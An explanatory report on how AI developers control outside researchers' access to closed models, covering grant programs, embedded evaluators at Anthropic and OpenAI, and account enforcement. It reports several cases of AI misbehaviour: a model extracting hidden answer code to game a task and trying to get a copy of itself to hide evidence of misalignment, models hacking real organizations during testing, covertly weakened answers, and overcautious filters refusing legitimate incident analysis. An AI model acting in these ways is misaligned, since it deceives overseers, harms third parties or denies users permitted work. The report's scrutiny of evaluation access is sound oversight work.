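# Developer-controlled researcher access and the suppression of critical AI research

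## Who controls outside access to closed AI models

Most leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are closed. Outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service, under an account that the developer can suspend. A scientist studying whether such a model gives dangerous advice, cheats at its tasks, or treats some users worse than others therefore needs the continuing permission of a company whose product the study might show to be flawed. This gives the company influence over what the public learns about its product, even if it doesn't want that influence.

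Developers give up control over access to open-weight models by publishing their weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Once they are published, anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it and examine its internals, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Researchers can use open-weight models to study some questions without relying on a developer for access, but not questions about a particular closed product.

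People reach a closed model through a chat website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's own program send thousands of requests and record the replies. Both require an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives AI developers more control over access than earlier internet companies had. Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public, but a chatbot's answers are not. Opening an account also means accepting the terms of service, a contract that the developer can enforce by closing the account or going to court. Those terms include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and outputs and causes most of the problems for researchers.

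### What each kind of access makes possible

An ordinary account gives a researcher the shallowest kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sorted access to the model into three depths. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes from a special version of the model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and lets the researcher train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the internals fully. Besides the model, a developer has records of what its customers do with it, internal documents, and staff who know things that no test would reveal.

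| Access | What the researcher gets | A question it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account or API | Answers to prompts | Does the model refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a rarer language? |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Answers without the usual refusals and filters | Does the model lack a dangerous skill, or only decline to show it? |
| Raw reasoning | The text the model produces before its answer | Did the model recognize the test as a test? |
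| Grey-box | Scores for each possible next word; further training | How little retraining does it take to strip out the safeguards? |
| White-box | The numbers inside the model as it works | Does the model internally represent a statement as false while asserting it? |
| Usage data | Records of customers' requests | How many laboratories use the model for work on dangerous viruses? |
| Employee-like access | Internal documents, systems and staff | Would the company's own monitoring catch a model that hid its misbehavior? |

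Grey-box access can reveal rare behavior that black-box testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 100,000 tries. A researcher who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing that answer, and will probably report that the model is safe. A researcher who can read the model's score for each possible next word can multiply the probabilities along the forbidden answer and get the one-in-100,000 figure directly. If customers send a million such requests a day, the model will produce about ten forbidden answers daily.

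METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had several of these kinds of access at once when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. METR caught the model extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer to a task. The incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR added that such pre-release tests cannot establish whether later models are merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring. An evaluator would need to see the company's internal systems to establish that. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

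Short access periods also limit outside evaluations. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why safety testing tends to break the rules

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, for example by asking a model for instructions for a weapon. Usage policies usually forbid such requests. In a blog post accompanying their 2024 paper of the same title, Longpre and colleagues listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited this research. They wrote that the terms are meant to deter abusers but also "inadvertently restrict" safety research, so they proposed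 that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith.

Developers have difficulty telling whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Under the definition that Longpre and colleagues adapted from the US Department of Justice, a good-faith researcher tests in a way designed to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to promote safety. Both conditions concern purpose and conduct outside the conversation, but the developer's logs contain only the conversation. A tester and an abuser may send the same prompts, with the same small variations, until one works. A thorough tester may well look more suspicious than an unskilled abuser because the tester has tried more prompts.

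### Refusal, penalty and deterrence

A developer can refuse a researcher access before a project begins by turning down an application to an access program, leaving it unanswered, or never offering the deeper access that the research question requires. It can also penalize the researcher afterwards. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its responses to policy breaches. In the second half of 2025 it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, but these figures cover all users and do not separate out researchers. Even if the developer does nothing, a researcher who fears losing an account needed for other work may drop the project or choose a less contentious one. This concern has persisted since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls on developers to promise not to retaliate, so that auditors and independent researchers can report critical findings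 without fear.

In June 2026 Anthropic briefly used a form of refusal that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to violate its terms. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "anti-science". Within about a day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. The limits targeted rival AI development, not criticism of Anthropic, but anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at that kind of work under the original policy could have recorded too low a score without being able to tell from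 the answers.

There are two different complaints about developer-controlled access: deliberate suppression and filtering. A developer deliberately suppresses research when it refuses a researcher access, or punishes or threatens them, because of what the research found or might find. Filtering occurs when a rule made for some other purpose stops critical work more often than favorable work, making the published findings more favorable than they should be.

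Safety rules stop some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's biology safeguards still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. An outsider with an ordinary account who tried to test Fable 5's knowledge of viruses would have tested Opus 5 instead. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that network defenders and researchers who study attacks have run into similar barriers. Developers do not always choose the rules themselves. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable from public release in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. The model returned two weeks later with a new guardrail that Anthropic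 said would reject some harmless requests.

None of this shows that the rules screen out criticism in particular. A rejected application or a closed account is not enough to establish either filtering or suppression. Showing suppression would take a sign of motive, such as an internal message, or a pattern in which critics lose their accounts while friendlier researchers run the same tests undisturbed. Comparing the projects that got access with those that did not would reveal filtering, but the developer holds the list of projects.

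### The developers' reasons for control

Some people who claim to be doing research are dangerous, including some who really are doing it. The most concrete recent evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Five of its cases concern biology.

In the first, an automatic filter blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, engineer them into infectious virus, and select the most harmful variants in live animals. Such work might help vaccine developers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. When Anthropic investigated, it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised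 where its traffic came from, and its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

The other four cases were less clear-cut. One researcher spent weeks, and thousands of messages, planning bird flu experiments. Filters on the stronger models limited this person to Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely unhindered.

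Anthropic calls these users "working scientists" and does not claim they meant harm. This strengthens the argument for control. If the text of a request does not show whether it is for vaccine or weapons research, a filter on that text will either block useful work or let dangerous work through, so the company has to look at who is asking. Anthropic therefore wants to check accounts and institutions, and to offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

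The example is weaker as a defense of control over research *on* AI. These scientists were using Claude as a tool, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of them was studying Claude or criticizing the company. In the venom and toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was evasion of regional restrictions, not the danger of the work. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's judgment, because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, understandably, since identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The platform operator's quick return suggests that bans are more likely to stop academics working under their real names than people with a supply of false identities. Longpre and colleagues warned of this asymmetry in 2024.

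Deeper kinds of access call for caution even when the researcher is honest, because a version of the model without refusals would also be useful to anyone who stole it. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves remove some of the guardrails when testing hacking ability. By August 2026, both had disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations and websites during safety testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These incidents support strict conditions for such tests, but they are a weaker reason to exclude outsiders, since the developers had these accidents too.

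Sharing usage data with outside researchers raises privacy problems. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them everyday civilian work. No outsider could have produced that count, and researchers might want to check it, but the underlying records are other people's conversations. In a separate investigation, Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies had been passing their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses, company data and working passwords. A developer that opened its logs to every qualified applicant would expose such material again.

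Protecting trade secrets is the reason for restricting access that is most open to abuse, though the threat of theft is real. The same report describes covert campaigns to copy Claude by collecting its answers in bulk and training other models on them. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, in a campaign aimed at the model's reasoning. Safety evaluators therefore need access to the same raw reasoning that competitors most want to steal. Developers respond by keeping some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers such review reasonable and says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions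 freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's word that the evidence supports the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use: confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, document rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let researchers probe a model's internals without holding a copy. These measures take staff time, which is the developers' remaining reason for limiting access. That reason is somewhat convincing in the weeks before a release, when the people who could help an evaluator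 are also finishing the model, but it is less convincing when applications go unanswered for months, because the company decides how many people read them.

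## How developers choose which researchers get access

Anyone in a supported country can pay for an ordinary account on a closed model without describing a research project. The developer decides who gets more than that. It may award free credits, share data or capabilities that it doesn't sell to the public, or invite an organization to work inside the company. Researchers compete for credits by filling in a public form. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, negotiate their access with the company and accept many more conditions on what they may publish.

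### Free credits

OpenAI takes applications all year for its Researcher Access Program, which subsidizes use of its API. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organization. Nonprofits that do research can also apply. All applicants must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Successful applicants get up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months and work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models.

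OpenAI checks that the applicant and institution are genuine, then judges whether the proposal is relevant and fits the program's objectives and research priorities. Research on some of those priorities could embarrass the company. On the application page, OpenAI asks how people could misuse its API, what kinds of red teaming would help developers, and what standards of fairness a language model should meet. It also welcomes questions it has not listed. The published criteria therefore don't exclude critical work, but "fit" is vague enough that a reviewer could reject an unwelcome project without breaking any rule.

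OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after a quarter's review ends. Someone who applies at the start of April has to wait for the June review and may be unable to start until August. This schedule makes it hard to test a model soon after its release.

OpenAI emails applicants after the review but doesn't promise to explain a refusal, and the FAQ describes no way to contest one. An applicant refused without explanation has to guess whether the problem was the method, the subject, doubts about the institution, or a shortage of credits.

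An applicant refused by this program can still pay to use the same models, so a rejection is weak evidence of suppression. How much it matters depends on the experiment and the researcher's budget. If each reply costs one cent, a $1,000 grant buys 100,000 replies, which gives a 63% chance of seeing, at least once, a forbidden answer that the model gives once in 100,000 tries. In a study of how a model carries out long tasks by itself, where each run might cost $5, the same grant pays for only 200 runs. A well-funded laboratory could pay for either experiment itself, but a doctoral student with no budget might have to drop the project. OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with limited resources.

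The credits don't provide deeper access either. OpenAI lists interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, among its interests, including whether researchers can identify the concepts a model is using. But an ordinary API account doesn't show a model's internals, so a researcher studying that question would usually need an open-weight model.

An award of credits does not exempt a researcher from OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think they have received a warning or suspension in error to appeal through its help center. A researcher could win credits for a red-teaming study and then lose the account because OpenAI mistook the tests for abuse.

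### Usage data

Some research needs information that no customer can buy. An economist studying whether ChatGPT is replacing translators, for example, would want to know who uses it and for what. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange, which gives selected outsiders "approved, privacy-safe" data about the use of its products under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI rules out sharing conversation data under any circumstances. Each project also gets $25,000 for its lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant or contractor, so a 12-month project would receive $115,000, more than a hundred times the largest Researcher Access grant.

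Applicants had less than four weeks to submit a three-page proposal, and OpenAI promised decisions by July 31. It said it would judge proposals on their relevance to its Economic Research team's priority questions, their rigor and feasibility, and their fit with the way the Exchange works, among other things. It gives priority to people who have already published on the subject or who hold their own unique data. That favors established academics, whereas the Researcher Access Program encourages early-stage researchers. Researchers without an institution can still apply. Applicants whose proposals match current priorities may get a follow-up conversation, and the person who would handle the data may face a technical screening. As with the credits, OpenAI doesn't promise to tell rejected applicants why.

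Honest answers to several of the priority questions could be unfavorable to OpenAI. The questions cover which occupations are losing work to AI, who is failing to benefit from it, and whether it is concentrating markets or making businesses dependent on a few platforms.

Researchers design the study and analyze the data independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

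Context is a broader ground for objecting to a paper than privacy. If a paper found that firms adopting ChatGPT hire 10% fewer junior staff, OpenAI could reasonably ask the economist to remove a table that would let readers identify a small firm. It could also object that the 10% figure is misleading without an estimate of the new jobs that AI creates elsewhere. The economist might disagree, and the argument could delay the paper for months. The request for proposals sets no time limit on the review and doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Its terms are preliminary, though, and a signed contract will settle them, so a good contract could resolve both points. The wording gives OpenAI an opportunity to delay or soften unwelcome findings, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

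Applicants must also list in advance which analyses, countries and groups of people fall outside the study. This helps protect privacy, because OpenAI can release only the data a project needs, but it also makes unexpected findings harder to follow up. If an economist studying productivity notices that one group of users seems to get worse results than another, the contract may not allow further investigation.

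Researchers rejected by the Exchange cannot buy the data instead. They can survey users or ask volunteers for their chat histories, but volunteers may differ from other users. They also cannot check the figures OpenAI publishes from its own records.

### Restricted capabilities

Developers also withhold some capabilities from ordinary customers for fear of misuse. Anthropic, for example, wants to offer its strongest biology capabilities through trusted-user programs. Being refused by such a program is more serious than being refused credits, because paying for an ordinary account does not remove the filters.

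Programs of this kind suit people who want to use the model for biology or network defense better than people who want to study the model itself. For example, a computer scientist who wants to measure whether a model's knowledge of viruses would help an amateur may have no virology laboratory or vaccine project to cite, and needs exactly the answers that the filters are meant to block. The staff who vet applicants may well decide that the project is legitimate. But if their criteria are based on professional need in biology, a drug company will pass more easily than a critic of the model. A program meant to serve both groups would need separate criteria for safety testing.

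### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

Developers grant the deepest access through agreements with particular organizations. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated tests of deception, hacking, and the ability to work autonomously for long periods and plan laboratory work. It describes these as open-ended tests in which the outside team applies its own methods.

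In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argued that external tests had often come too late. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wrote that evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company might have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could have tried to sabotage the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

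Apollo's main example was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's warning about the limits of its own pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gives it some support.

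Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let evaluators in before Apollo published this argument on September 29, 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. The companies could therefore decide whom to let in and on what terms.

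### METR at Anthropic

Amodei's pledge named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the two organizations already knew each other well. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are sensible, but the company applies them itself. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a test can mislead when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it for money.

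The terms are generous by the standards of the programs above. Сизов (2026) describes them in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

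Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic financially, so it may well meet Anthropic's criteria. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a finding that leading AI models are unsafe could hurt that business. A rule against shareholding and financial dependence would not cover this conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

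METR's first major study under high access gives some evidence of how the arrangement works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

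METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. The finding was inconvenient for Anthropic. The report led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the short list of categories in the October announcement. The study began two months before the announcement, so an older agreement may have governed it. If not, the announced limits protect METR less than they appear to. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right and included a table of the important evidence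 it could and could not discuss.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The disagreement about the threshold was real, but METR endorsed the more important conclusion, so a harsher verdict would be a better test of the arrangement.

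Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants.

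Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto and METR's later criticism answer part of the charge, since a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish either November document in that form. The point about authority still stands, because although Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident examiners in banks, those examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it.

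### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organization works on a subject it agreed on with OpenAI. Several agreements involve checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
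| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Use of its own tools on the internals of OpenAI's models |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records for that run |
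| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |

METR can set its own priorities within its assigned training run, but OpenAI keeps more control over Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior, than Anthropic claims over METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details, so Transluce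 will be writing its first report while still negotiating the next assessment.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be useful, but it does not make Goodfire a fourth independent auditor.

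The terms disappointed many safety researchers, who compared them with Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

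An assessor who is checking one training run doesn't need every Slack channel, and those channels contain plenty of private and commercial material. But a narrow scope works only if OpenAI and the assessor have guessed correctly where the problems are. Mowshowitz seems about right in judging that the assessors are credible and their projects valuable, but that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

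### What employees may tell evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to request. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of employee interviews. In her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors can really talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps assessors who already know whom to ask for, but does little for employees who want to raise a concern quietly.

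Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not report the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it when Apollo cannot establish it independently.

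In October 2026, a month before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organization. The dispute was about what employees may disclose and involved no outside applicant for access, so it is not evidence that OpenAI turns away critical researchers. Companies can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality, even when the recipient works on safety. But the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders, and an evaluator who relies on interviews would then learn less. Clear written permission to speak to embedded evaluators would reduce that risk. Anthropic's instruction to staff to treat METR like colleagues comes closer to such permission than OpenAI's list of approved names.

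### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be justified when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it, but it could also postpone an embarrassing result until after a product launch.

The agreement with Apollo has the clearest protection against suppression. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Apollo's two reports will therefore include the questions it could not assess. However, unfavorable findings often rest on confidential evidence, so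 OpenAI could cite confidentiality to have evidence removed when its real objection is to the finding.

Transluce controls what goes in its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It also accepted a stricter condition that bars it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, but the case for embedding evaluators rested largely on the dangers of models used inside the company before release. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and that OpenAI's tests miss the deception, it can tell the public only if it can show the problem in a released model too.

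OpenAI cannot completely suppress such a finding, because Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure. This arrangement therefore protects against managers hiding a problem from the board, but much less against the board itself choosing to keep it quiet.

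Transluce will also publish a list of the further access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. It plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers will be able to see what OpenAI withheld from an organization it had already admitted. OpenAI has not promised a comparable account of the applications for credits or usage data that it rejects.

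## How terms of service and account enforcement reach researchers

Most outside researchers use ordinary accounts, under the same terms of service as other customers. Developers enforce those terms largely with software, so a researcher may first learn of a problem from an email notice that the account has been disabled.

### From a rule to a closed account

Enforcement begins when a request breaks the usage policy. Longpre and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the output is legal. Someone who gets a model to write hate speech in order to measure how easily it does so has broken the policy.

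Staff could not read every conversation, so developers run classifiers, separate AI systems that read the traffic and estimate whether it belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI described "a mix of reviewers and automated systems" for catching misuse of GPT-4. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was running classifiers on its Fable models, Opus 5.5 and several others, mainly to detect hacking and biology.

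The consequences of a flag can be mild. If a classifier marks a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as hacking-related, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reruns the request on Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The user keeps the account, and the session stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back.

A warning is more serious. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that a software developer received one for "Cyber Abuse" after using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to review the security of their own code. A warning gives a researcher the chance to stop or explain, but Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts without one.

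A suspension can stop work that had nothing to do with the offending requests. Dev.ua reported that when OpenAI blocked Denis Kirev's account in June 2026, an assistant for managers that he had built on OpenAI's models also stopped working. A university group that runs all its studies through one account could lose a harmless translation project because one member was red teaming, and it might also lose its unspent credit. Longpre and colleagues describe blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, which can make it hard to start again under a new account. Even a short suspension can ruin a study that depends on timing, such as a test of a model in the week of its release.

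The last step is an appeal, if the developer offers one. Users who think OpenAI has closed their account by mistake can appeal through a link in the notice or an online form, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. OpenAI asks for account details and "relevant usage context", where a researcher could explain the experiment. If the appeal fails, the decision may be final. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a specialized team had already reviewed a user's case by hand, and a support representative told the user that support could not reverse a final decision or start a second review.

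Anthropic's figures show roughly one overturned ban for every thirty appeals in the second half of 2025, which suggests that a researcher shouldn't count on getting an account back. The low rate doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewers are unfair, because plenty of spammers and fraudsters presumably appeal too.

### Why critics and abusers trip the same filters

OpenAI's reports on malicious use give some idea of what it looks for. In one case it banned hackers who had asked for phishing emails and researched freely available tools for controlling other people's computers. Most of their requests drew on public information, and the model either refused or told them nothing new. In another case, it disabled accounts whose users' requests included summaries of vulnerability reports and ideas for exploiting the flaws.

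Security researchers routinely read vulnerability reports and study attackers' tools. The hackers presumably stood out because they also made plainly malicious requests, such as asking for phishing messages aimed at cryptocurrency traders. But a thorough study of whether a model helps attackers would include the same mix of requests, because the researcher wants to test each stage of an attack. Even if the model refused every request, which would be a reassuring result, the researcher's account would still have a history consisting entirely of forbidden requests.

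Researchers also repeat the same queries in ways that ordinary customers do not. On the day OpenAI blocked Kirev, he was running automated tests that replayed the same conversations. He had also noticed a $27 bill for an API he barely used, a sign that someone had stolen his key. Kirev guessed that OpenAI's software mistook this combination for an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, but OpenAI may have had another reason. Researchers replay a conversation thousands of times to measure rare behavior, and a competitor might do the same to gather training data.

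Even an accurate filter will flag many innocent people if abusers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a serious abuser, and a filter flags 99% of abusers and only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it will correctly flag 99 abusers and wrongly flag about 1,000 other users, so about ten in every eleven flagged accounts will be innocent. These mistakes will fall mostly on people whose requests look like abuse, especially those who test models for dangerous behavior.

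Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyze a break-in by OpenAI's internal model, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The models' safeguards treated the analysis of attack code and logs as an attack and refused many of the requests. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. Anthropic had no obvious reason to obstruct an inquiry into a competitor's model, so the refusals much more likely came from an overcautious filter. They still made it harder for the victim of a serious AI incident to find out what had happened.

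A human reviewer could resolve many such cases by asking who the user is and what the work is for. Whether that happens depends on how the company enforces its terms, and outsiders know only what the company chooses to publish about that.

### What seven companies disclosed in 2024

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the enforcement policies of seven AI companies. They asked whether each company explained in significant detail how it caught and punished violations, whether it gave users a reason when it acted against them, and whether users could appeal.

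| Company | Explained its enforcement process | Gave users reasons | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Little or nothing | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | Little or nothing | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Little or nothing | No | No |
| Midjourney | Little or nothing | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Little or nothing | No | No |

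None of the seven companies gave users a specific explanation of why a prompt had broken the rules. This weakened the appeals that OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered, because it is hard to contest an accusation without knowing what led to it. A researcher who had sent 5,000 test prompts would have had to defend all of them. Only Inflection offered both an appeals process and even a general explanation.

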